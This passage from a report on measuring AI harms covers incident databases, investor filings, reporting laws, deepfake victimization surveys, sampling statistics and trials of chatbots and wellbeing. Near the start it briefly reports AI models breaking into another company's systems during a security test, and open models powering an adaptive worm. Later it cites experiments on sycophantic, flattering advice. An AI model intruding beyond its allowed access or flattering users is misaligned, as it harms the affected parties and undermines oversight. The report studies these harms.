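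Companies' internal records also capture only some of the incidents that occur. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, other developers looked for similar incidents and found some they had not noticed before. A company's internal count could therefore rise after an attention shock, just as the number of news stories can.

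Matias and Zhang are more concerned about systems that no large developer monitors. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, and the company that made it will have no record of its use. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Even the complete logs of OpenAI and Anthropic would not include activity on these systems, so Matias and Zhang call for incident reporting that is independent of developers.

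### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose in their filings any risks that could matter financially to investors. Two studies from autumn 2026 checked whether known AI incidents appear in these filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies and read what each company filed over the following 12 months. The companies specifically mentioned only four incidents (1.3%) and referred to three more indirectly, through a related legal consequence.

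*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar result in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the AIM. Companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. The study also applied a looser test, counting an incident as covered if the company had warned of that type of risk at any time before the incident or in its next filing. Half of the incidents were still not covered. By this test, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes of driver-assistance software, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

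The few incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla found in filings had mostly cost the company money or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million linked to its house-pricing algorithm, and General Motors about $478 million linked to its Cruise robotaxis. The researchers found no sign that more severe incidents were more likely to appear in filings, although seven cases are too few to rule out a link. An incident's absence from filings therefore doesn't mean that it was minor or that the company broke the law.

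The number of company filings that mention AI risk would also be a misleading measure of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Most of the warnings are general. If an incident occurred after a company had warned of that type of risk, the company usually left the wording unchanged in its next filing or made only vague edits. The increase mainly reflects changes in what lawyers and investors expect.

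Neither study can show how many incidents the databases miss, because both take their incidents from the databases. To estimate that number, researchers would have to start with incidents from filings and look for them in the AIID. Filings contain too few incidents for this, and a loss of $300 million is likely to make the news anyway. Filings also leave out most of the organisations involved. Of the 9,001 incidents that the larger study began with, 6,771 had no connection to a company that files with the US regulator.

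### What the new reporting laws will make public

Mandatory reporting could give researchers the independent list they lack, but lawmakers have mostly designed the rules for regulators. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed these rules as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, under a definition that excludes many harms | No duty to publish or combine the reports |
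| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | No duty to publish individual reports |

California's law provides for a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary from a state office, beginning in 2027. This might give researchers a total, but they could not match anonymous cases to the AIID or check them for duplicates. In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about general-purpose models go to the AI Office, so no single body is certain to hold them all.

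None of the three laws would do much about self-harm. The American laws cover catastrophes, and a chatbot's bad answer to a suicidal teenager does not legally count as one. Deepfake scams mostly fall outside them too, because the person responsible is a criminal using someone else's tool.

The number of official reports will also depend on how companies read the rules. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post by a training company, Hennis (2026) argues that EU law may not have required a report that OpenAI submitted. If cautious companies report doubtful cases and others wait until they are certain, a ranking by number of reports would make the cautious companies look worse. Totals from the first few years will be especially hard to interpret, because they will rise as companies learn what to submit. A regulator could make the totals far more useful by asking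 each company to report with its incidents how many users its system had, or how many tasks it handled, in the same period.

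## Asking people directly in surveys and panels

In a population survey, researchers ask a sample of people whether a harm has happened to them, so they also hear from victims who never told a journalist, a regulator or a helpline. Criminologists took up this method half a century ago because police records miss crimes, much as AI incident databases miss harms.

### What crime surveys found

The US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) began in 1973. Interviewers question everyone aged 12 or over living at a random sample of addresses. For each crime a person describes, they ask what happened, whether anyone told the police and, if not, why not. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) is based on interviews with 152,150 people in 101,980 households.

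The survey covers both reported and unreported crimes, so it measures the reporting rate, a figure that AI researchers lack. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* shows that the police heard about almost half of violent crimes in 2024. The share was 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. Police records therefore overstate robbery relative to rape and sexual assault by a factor of about three.

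The reporting rate can also change quickly. Asher writes in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that the share of violent crimes, excluding simple assault, reported to the police rose from around half to over 60% in 2024. Some of that rise may be chance, since the survey's margins of error were unusually wide that year. If the rise was real, it would have increased the number of crimes known to the police by about a fifth even if the amount of crime had stayed the same. Police forces have collected reports for far longer than any AI database has, so a stable reporting rate for AI harms would be surprising.

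Surveys and police records sometimes disagree about the trend. *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, from the Council on Criminal Justice, describes the widest recent gap. The FBI's police figures showed violent crime falling by 2% between 2021 and 2022, while the survey showed a steep rise, which Crime in America's *USDOJ-States With The Highest Rates For Violent And Property Crimes* puts at 44%. For 2024, when the gap was smaller, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) compares the FBI's total with only the crimes that survey respondents said they had reported to the police. The FBI's figure fell by about 5%, while the survey's rose slightly, within its margin of error. Unreported crime can't explain that difference. The remaining explanations are sampling error, differences in definition and how police record the crimes reported to them.

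A survey is therefore a second measurement with its own errors. But Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the two measures have mostly moved together, and that when they don't, criminologists know something needs explaining. People who count AI incidents seldom have a second series to compare with the first.

### Who gets asked

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. A person with a 1 in 10,000 chance represents 10,000 people, and researchers can calculate how far luck alone is likely to move the result from the true figure.

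Most surveys about AI use opt-in panels instead. People sign up with a polling company to answer questions for small rewards, and nobody knows how likely each person was to join. The company sets quotas so that the sample matches the census on traits such as age, gender and region. This corrects for those traits but not for others that may matter more. Suppose 10% of adults spend most of the day online, and 5% of that group are victims of some online harm, compared with 1% of everyone else. The true prevalence is 1.4%. If that group makes up 30% of the sample, the survey estimate will be 2.2%, even if the sample matches the census on age, gender and region.

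Refusals weaken probability samples too. In the 2025 crime survey, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of the eligible people in those households did, so interviewers reached about 41% of eligible people. Those who refused may have had different experiences from those who took part. But the researchers know which addresses they chose, so they can check whether some kinds of neighbourhood are missing, which isn't possible for people who never joined a panel.

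### Surveys of deepfake abuse

Researchers have run more surveys on sexual deepfakes than on any other AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this harm is now common enough for surveys to detect, and that collecting individual incidents can't keep up with it.

Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) ran the largest survey, reported in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. In mid-2023, they questioned 16,693 adults in ten countries through the polling company YouGov, using quotas. They asked respondents whether, since the age of 18, anyone had created an image of them without permission in which "their face and/or body were digitally altered" to show them in a nude or sexual way. Overall, 8.0% said this had happened (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 8.7%).

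Umbach and colleagues also cite their earlier figure of 1.2% for deepfakes, from the same survey. It counts only respondents who reported an altered image and then confirmed in follow-up questions that it was a video and a deepfake. The wider definition includes crude edits made without AI, while the narrower one excludes still images and victims who didn't know how the video was made. Changing the definition changed the estimate by a factor of nearly seven, many times more than the margin of error.

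One result suggests that the wider question captures many experiences other than serious abuse. Men were more likely than women to report an altered image (9.4% against 6.6%), although an analysis of Grok's output in early 2026 found that about 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing appeared to be women. Some men may have been reporting jokes between friends. When asked about their most significant experience of any kind of image abuse, men were more likely than women to call it funny or flattering, and women reported more harm to their mental health. About 61% of all victims reported at least one harm, so even a truthful "yes" doesn't always mean that the person was harmed.

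Three later surveys each reported a figure of one in 25, but they measured different things. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) describes the child-safety charity's annual survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17. In the 2025 survey, one in 25 teenagers said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude.

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports household surveys in 11 countries, each of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17. In some of these countries, one child in 25 said that someone had turned their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year. The samples were designed to cover all or nearly all of each country, which makes them the best evidence so far on children. UNICEF says that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" such abuse, but it projected that figure from about 11,000 interviews by applying each country's percentage to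 its estimated number of children online. For a country at 4%, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%.

The Australian figure is the easiest to misread because it counts close friends of victims as well as victims. According to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page by an Australian member of parliament, researchers surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. One victim with five close friends who know about it can produce six positive answers, so the share of victims must be lower than 4% and could be much lower.

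In Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026), 36.3% of 557 American teenagers said that someone had made an AI nude of them without consent, and 55.3% said they had used a "nudify" tool to make at least one image. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 American teenagers in late 2025, only 8% said they had made AI sexual content. Both samples came from opt-in panels, so that recruitment method can't fully explain Steel's far higher numbers.

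| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries | Digitally altered nude or sexual image, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Same survey | Same adults | Deepfake video, since age 18 | 1.2% |
| Thorn | US teenagers | Victim of a deepfake nude | 4% |
| UNICEF | About 11,000 children, 11 countries | Sexual deepfake in the past year | Up to 4% |
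| Kate Chaney | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18 | Self or a close friend, before age 18 | At least 4% |
| Steel | 557 US teenagers | AI nude made without consent | 36.3% |

Several features of Steel's survey could have inflated its results. Of 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, which included the questions, 967 agreed, and parents who already had a reason to worry may have agreed more often. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to take part, 264 turned out to be outside the 13-to-17 age range, although the panel company had drawn them from children whose parents had put them forward. The answer scale ran from "I have never done this" to "I have done this on a regular basis", and four of the five options counted as a yes, so a teenager clicking at random would report the experience 80% of the time. If 45% of the participants had clicked at random and nobody had been a victim, the survey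 would still have shown a rate of 36%.

Steel removed people who answered too fast or in obvious patterns, so the share of careless answers was probably well below 45%. He also considers his figures a minimum, since he didn't ask about images made by adults. But he found no significant difference between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds in any activity, which is easier to explain if many answers were noise. Until someone gets a similar result from a probability sample, UNICEF's and Thorn's figures are more believable.

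### Setting the surveys beside the counts

The study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases found 447 that involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation of children. UNICEF's projection of 1.2 million victims covers only one year and 11 countries, while the databases cover many years and the whole world. Even if two thirds of the positive survey answers were mistakes, the projection would still equal around 900 victims per database entry. A single entry can cover many victims at one school, as in the New Jersey case that Common Sense Media describes, where boys made fake nudes of more than 30 classmates, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

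Other survey answers help to explain why so few cases become public. The research project behind UNICEF's figures also asked about online sexual abuse generally. According to UNICEF's *Six ways to help end online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, a third of the children who had experienced it told nobody, and 3% reported it to the police or a helpline. Among the adults surveyed by Umbach and colleagues, 30.9% of victims of any image abuse had told nobody, but 38.8% had made some kind of report. The adults' reporting rate is higher partly because it includes asking a website to take the image down. A reporting rate is useful for interpreting a count only if both cover the same kind of report.

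A survey could help explain a rise in reports to a British helpline. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes to the Report Remove service in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate has roughly doubled. This may be because more children are victims, more have heard of the service, or more suspect that an image is fake. Britain has roughly 4.8 million people aged 12 to 17. If we assume that 1% of them are victims each year, that is 48,000 children, fewer than 2% of whom would be reporting to the service. A yearly survey that asked victims whether they had contacted the service would show whether that share was rising.

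For chatbots and mental health, the available surveys mostly measure exposure. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support, and another in which 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Tens of millions of people could therefore receive bad advice, compared with 12 matching AIID entries for 2025. But we can't tell from either survey result how many of these users a chatbot harmed or helped.

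### Experience and worry

Surveys get much higher percentages when they ask about worry than when they ask about victimization, so a headline writer can choose between very different figures for what sounds like the same problem. In some of the countries UNICEF surveyed, up to two thirds of children worried that someone could use AI to make sexual images of them. Common Sense Media found that 67% of American teenagers were at least somewhat worried, about 17 times the 4% that Thorn found had been victims.

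People worry about what they have heard as well as what has happened to them, so a surge of attention can raise survey measures of worry just as it raises news counts. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that in 2023 and 2024 about half of Americans believed crime was elevated, while police figures showed the opposite trend. If a scandal at one school is in the news for a month, pupils at a thousand other schools may start to worry. Using their survey answers to confirm that the news reflects growing abuse would count the same coverage twice.

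Fear itself does harm. Among the worried teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey, 9% had deleted social media accounts entirely, or about 6% of all the teenagers surveyed. That is more than the share in Thorn's survey who said they had been victims. A study of how deepfakes affect young people's lives should count these deletions, but as an effect of fear rather than as evidence of how common deepfakes are.

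Publicity can also affect people's answers about their own experience, though less strongly, by helping them recognise past harms. Interviewers can limit this by describing the event in concrete terms and leaving out labels that come and go in the news.

### When most of the positives are false

A small proportion of people will wrongly say yes to almost any survey question because they misread it, click the wrong box, joke, or remember something that happened outside the period. As with the software that sorts news articles and posts, such errors matter most when genuine cases are rare. If 0.5% of people were true victims, 90% of them said so, and 1% of everyone else wrongly said yes, about 69% of the yes answers would be false.

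| Per 100,000 people | Number | Say yes |
|---|---|---|
| True victims | 500 | 450 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,445 |

The survey shows a prevalence of about 1.4%, nearly three times the true figure, and 69% of the people who said yes were not victims. Interviewing more people only narrows the margin of error around 1.4%, which makes the wrong figure look more reliable.

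If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards. Let *s* be the share of true victims who say yes and *f* the share of other people who do. Then

true prevalence = (observed prevalence − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, an observed 4% implies a true prevalence of 3.4%, so Thorn's figure would be only slightly too high. An observed 1.2%, the figure for deepfake videos, would imply only 0.2%. The actual error in the 1.2% may be smaller, because respondents had to get through several follow-up questions, which should have removed many careless answers. Still, the result depends heavily on the error rate *f*, which surveys of AI harm rarely report. Researchers can estimate it by asking about something that can't have happened, such as harm from an app that doesn't exist, and counting how many people say yes.

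Follow-up questions are the main remedy. In the crime survey, interviewers collect details of each incident, including its time, place, offender and consequences. For a deepfake, an interviewer could ask when it happened, whether the respondent saw the image, how they knew it was fake and what they did next. If these questions removed 90% of the false cases in the example and wrongly removed 5% of the true ones, about 428 true cases and 100 false ones would remain. The estimate would be 0.53%, close to the true 0.5%, and the share of false cases would drop from 69% to 19%.

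Only people who answer yes to a screening question get the follow-up questions, so the survey misses victims who answer no. Researchers can question a small random sample of the people who answered no in more depth, but this is expensive because nearly all of them will have nothing to report.

### How many people it takes to see a rise

Detecting a change in a rare harm takes a much larger sample than most AI surveys have. Suppose prevalence rises from *p*₁ = 1.0% to *p*₂ = 1.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and a 5% chance of announcing one when nothing has changed. With a separate random sample each time, the number of people needed in each is

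*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

which comes to 7.84 × 0.0247 / 0.000025, or about 7,700. A harm could therefore grow by half, and two surveys of 1,000 people each would probably miss it. By the same formula, repeating UNICEF's survey with 1,000 children in a country at 4% would reliably detect a rise only if the figure reached nearly 7%.

False positives make this worse because they make the relative change look smaller. If the true prevalence in the earlier example doubled from 0.5% to 1.0%, the observed figure would rise by only 31%, from 1.45% to 1.89%. Detecting the doubling would take about 4,700 people per survey if every answer were accurate, and about 13,000 with these error rates.

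Real surveys need even more respondents, because they interview several people in one household or neighbourhood, which yields less information than interviewing the same number chosen separately. In Truman and Tapp's figures, the rate of violent crime fell from 28.7 per 1,000 people in 2024 to 25.7 in 2025. The difference of 3.0 has a standard error of about 2.5, so chance could explain it even though the 2025 survey included more than 150,000 people. The 31% fall in aggravated assault was statistically significant.

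The questions also have to stay the same for results to be comparable between years. Education Week (2026) reports that Thorn has run similar surveys since 2019 but adapts them to new trends online, which keeps them relevant but makes such comparisons risky. Common Sense Media cites another Thorn report, from 2025, in which 6% of young people said they were direct victims of deepfake nudes. A change from 6% to 4% is not evidence of a decline unless the samples and questions match.

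The crime survey's statisticians faced this problem when they rewrote their questionnaire. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* explains that they split the 2024 sample, using the old questions for one part and the new questions for the other. The old questions gave a rate of 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people, and the new ones gave 28.7. Comparing the old-question rate for 2024 with the new-question rate for 2025 would show a 10% rise, whereas the new questions, used for both years, suggest a fall. Thorn or UNICEF could also split their samples whenever they change a question, though they would need a larger sample for that year.

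### What a panel adds

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly. Separate surveys in two different years might both find that 5% of people were scammed in the past year. Only a panel can show whether the same people are scammed each year or different ones are, and the two cases call for different kinds of help.

Panels also show what came first. In this invented example, researchers measure loneliness twice among people who used chatbots heavily or lightly throughout.

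| Invented example | Lonely in January | Lonely in July |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot users | 40% | 40% |
| Light chatbot users | 20% | 20% |

The January answers show that heavy users were already more likely to be lonely, and the gap didn't widen over the next six months. A single survey in July would find only that heavy users were twice as likely to be lonely, which a newspaper might report as chatbots making people lonely. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, or chatbots may have made heavy users lonely before January. A better panel would therefore recruit people before they start using chatbots. Even then, people who take up chatbots may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their later loneliness, so working out the cause usually takes a natural or randomised experiment.

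Earlier interviews also help with misdated memories. People often remember a striking event as more recent than it was, so a question about the past year picks up some cases from the year before. Crime survey interviewers return to the same addresses every six months, so they can ask what has happened since the last visit and set aside anything the person described then. Umbach and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about all of adult life, but the answers can't show a recent fall in victimization, because someone who was a victim at 20 still counts as one at 50.

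The main weakness of a panel is dropout. Suppose 50 of 1,000 members suffer a harm, and 40% of them leave before the next survey, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 885 people who remain, 30 are victims, so prevalence appears to be 3.4% instead of 5%. Researchers can compare the earlier answers of those who left and those who stayed, and give more weight to the remaining members who most resemble the leavers. This adjustment fails if the harm happened after people's last interview and made them leave. Paying members to answer a few questions when they quit would reveal some of these cases.

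Surveys and panels are also slow. Umbach and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and published this paper in 2025, by which time deepfake tools had changed. The final figures from the 2025 crime survey are due in 2027. A team looking for early signs of a new harm would do better to read complaints and users' posts, then add questions about what it finds to the next survey.

### What nobody can report about themselves

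Respondents can describe only what they know. A person whose loan application failed may not know that software made the decision, and someone whose image circulates in a private chat may never see it. Researchers can get around this by asking about the outcome, such as a refused loan or money sent to a caller who claimed to be a relative, and then looking for AI's role in other records. With panel members' permission, they could also link survey answers to chatbot logs, which would reveal dangerous replies that the members found helpful.

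Some people are also unable to report harm themselves. Someone with a delusion that a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to describe it as one, and a survey of private households misses people in hospital. Interviewers can ask relatives instead, but relatives may know little about private conversations.

The crime survey leaves out murder because its figures come from interviews with victims, and surveys of AI harm will also miss suicides and other deaths. Counts of those deaths have to come from death certificates, inquests and court records. A panel member who dies between two waves looks like any other dropout, even after years of taking part, unless researchers check the death register.

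## Natural and randomised experiments

A survey might find that 26% of the people who use a chatbot are in distress, but it can't show how many of them would have been in distress anyway. What would have happened to the same people without AI is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the same person with and without a chatbot over the same months, so researchers estimate the counterfactual from other people who are as similar as possible.

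### Difference-in-differences

In a natural experiment, an event that researchers didn't arrange, such as a ban or a gradual launch, exposes some people to a technology and not others. The usual way to analyse one is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among the exposed − change among the unexposed

In this invented example, a new chatbot becomes available in one region but not in another, between the second survey and the third.

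| Share of people in distress (invented) | Two years before | Just before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed region | 18% | 20% | 26% |
| Unexposed region | 19% | 21% | 24% |

The effect is (26 − 20) − (24 − 21) = 3 percentage points. Looking only at the exposed region would give 6 points, which includes the 3-point rise that also happened where nobody had the chatbot. Comparing the two regions only after the launch would give 2 points, because the exposed region started 1 point lower.

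The answer of 3 points is correct only if distress would have risen equally in both regions without the chatbot, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether distress rose equally in both regions beforehand, as it did here, by 2 points each. If distress in the exposed region had started at 15%, it would already have been rising by 3 points more than in the other region, and the whole effect could be a continuation of that trend.

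The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement, especially when the groups start far apart. Suppose distress rises from 20% to 24% in the unexposed group and from 10% to 13% in the exposed group. If both groups would otherwise have risen by the same number of percentage points, the exposed group should have reached 14%, so it did better than expected by 1 point. But if distress tends to grow in proportion to its starting level, the exposed group should have reached 12%, so it did worse by 1 point.

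### Facebook at American colleges

The best model for measuring a technology's harm in this way comes from social media. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's gradual rollout. Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages, requiring users to have an email address from one of them, before opening to the public in September 2006. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

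The researchers collected the dates when 775 colleges got access to Facebook, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these with a national survey of students, run twice a year since 2000 with the same questions about mental health. The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the researchers compared whole colleges before and after Facebook arrived. Their main analysis covers 359,827 responses.

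Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues translate this into a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. It was stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus and so were more likely to miss social events.

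Before Facebook arrived, colleges that were about to get it were not visibly worsening faster than the others. The researchers also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. That comparison doesn't depend on colleges following parallel trends.

A gradual launch also creates a technical problem. The standard regression partly compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that already had it. If harm builds up over time, students at the second group of colleges are still getting worse, which makes them a poor baseline. Suppose newly exposed students worsen by 2 points in a year, while students exposed earlier worsen by another 1 point. The comparison gives an effect of 1 point instead of 2. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with newer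 methods that avoid such comparisons, and found effects that grew over time.

The most serious objection, raised by Eckles (2023) in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, is that the study relies heavily on comparing elite universities, which got Facebook early, with colleges that got it late, including community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook, which makes it less believable that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059, which is no longer statistically significant, and leaving out the last group also removes significance.

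Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low, because those students had the longest exposure and some of the study's analyses suggest larger effects on students at higher risk. Eckles accepts this point about the average effect, but he questions whether the comparison identifies an effect of Facebook at all. The check on earlier trends doesn't resolve this, because its margins of error are too wide to rule out a fair amount of bias. The study is good evidence that early Facebook did some harm, though it is less conclusive than its sample size suggests. It also covers a version of Facebook that lacked most of the features of later social media.

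### Bans and interruptions

Most chatbots were released to the public without a college-by-college rollout. People in many countries could sign up for ChatGPT as soon as it came out, so researchers could not compare colleges that got access earlier with those that got it later. They have instead looked for places where access stopped.

Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The ban is a useful natural experiment because the regulator's reasons had nothing to do with how Italians were working or feeling. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the ban rose. Later analyses of programmers'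 activity during the ban found anything from no systematic effect to a modest gain from having access. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a comparison of Italian companies' share prices, which suggested the ban had hurt businesses.

These studies measured the benefits people lost when ChatGPT became unavailable, not whether Italians were less distressed, less dependent or less often deceived during the ban. A researcher could use the same four weeks to study calls to crisis lines, but the result would be hard to interpret because many users found a way around the ban, and harms that build up over months would not disappear in four weeks.

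In 2023 Replika, an app whose companion chatbots people use for friendship or romance, removed erotic role-play, to the dismay of many users. Comparing users' distress before and after such a change, or during a service outage, measures the harm of losing a companion chatbot rather than the harm of having one. Someone can be worse off after losing a chatbot because it was good for them or because they had become dependent on it. To tell which, researchers would have to follow users long enough to see whether they ended up better or worse off than before the loss.

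Some researchers study the start of use instead. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies difference-in-differences to social media users who took up companion chatbots, and checks earlier trends. These users chose for themselves whether to start. A person might download a companion in the week after a break-up, and their posts would grow sadder from that week even if the chatbot had no effect. Parallel trends before the download wouldn't rule this out, because the break-up happened at about the same time as the download.

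### A natural experiment that found harm

The clearest natural experiment on harm from AI concerns learning, and it compares types of problems rather than groups of people. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied an online maths platform that American schools and colleges use. Some of its practice problems consisted of text that students could easily paste into ChatGPT, while others relied on graphs and were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on text problems fell relative to graph problems, and so did their results on text problems in supervised tests, where using AI was difficult.

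The same students did both kinds of problem, so a general decline in effort or ability after the pandemic should have affected both. A change in teaching that affected only text problems could still distort the estimate. The method measures only the difference between the two kinds, so if copying answers also weakened students' work on graphs, the full harm is larger than the estimate. The comparison would be less useful today because current chatbots can read graphs.

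*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the Stanford education initiative SCALE, covers 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. The collection includes descriptive studies and reviews, so the other 97% were not all failures. A fairer comparison uses the 868 newest papers, of which 201 were randomised trials or similar designs and 32 passed. The reviewers used a language model for the first round of screening, so they may have missed some good studies.

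The 52 papers suggest that students learn more when they use AI to understand material than when it produces work for them, although neither use has consistent effects. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Several other studies found that students liked working with AI but didn't learn more from it. A survey asking students whether AI helps them learn could therefore be misleading, even if everyone answered honestly.

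Pooling more studies doesn't help if the studies are weak. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined many studies of AI in education. All 39 found benefits, but the auditors found serious flaws in this research. The economist David Deming (2026) reviewed more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* that the few good studies available in January showed clear harm to learning from AI used without guidance, but that the larger set gave him some cause for optimism. A school that had generalised from either the 39 meta-analyses or the first few trials would have been too confident.

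### Randomised trials of chatbots and wellbeing

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets which treatment. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, including in ways nobody measured, so researchers don't have to assume parallel trends.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials of chatbots and wellbeing, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

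By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but had slightly less contact with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so neither change shows an effect of ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused both.

People in the trial who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how long to use it, so this part of the trial is effectively a panel survey. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but growing loneliness may still have led to heavier use. The trial therefore does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely.

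Adjusting for time spent weakens even the randomised comparison between versions. After that adjustment, people with a voice chatbot scored about 0.1 points lower on dependence, on a five-point scale, than people with text. But the voice versions also led people to talk longer, for about 6 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which brings back differences between people that randomisation had removed.

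Dropout is a bigger concern, because 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the study, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the task for three days in a row. If people who found the chatbot upsetting dropped out sooner with one version than with another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The participants also differed greatly from the users in the best-known lawsuits. Their average age was 40, and most had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers watched for extreme use but saw none, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

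Other trials varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to set how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood briefly but brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. To measure the effect of repeated use, the researchers compared these people with another 1,506 who talked to the AI only once. About 87% of the second group answered the final survey a month later, a much higher rate than in the OpenAI trial. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparing many conversations with one gives weaker evidence than comparing levels of relationship-seeking.

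Trials that include people without a chatbot can estimate the effect of having one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with Replika for three weeks while a control group did an activity without AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial with American college students of an app called Flourish, whose chatbot recommends exercises from research on wellbeing. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites a similar six-week study in which students with such an app fared better than students without it. Because that app was designed to improve wellbeing, the result is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

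The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group does. According to the same review, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A chatbot could therefore be good for someone who would otherwise watch videos but bad for someone who would otherwise ring a friend. To estimate the harm in a population, researchers would need to know how many people are in each position.

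Researchers have also begun to test the effects of specific kinds of bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises experiments in which people received sycophantic advice, which flatters them or takes their side. In one, the advice made people less inclined to act considerately towards others, and in another, repeated exposure affected their satisfaction with their social lives. These experiments measure effects on ordinary users that would never lead to an incident report, because no single conversation goes badly enough.

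### The school restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

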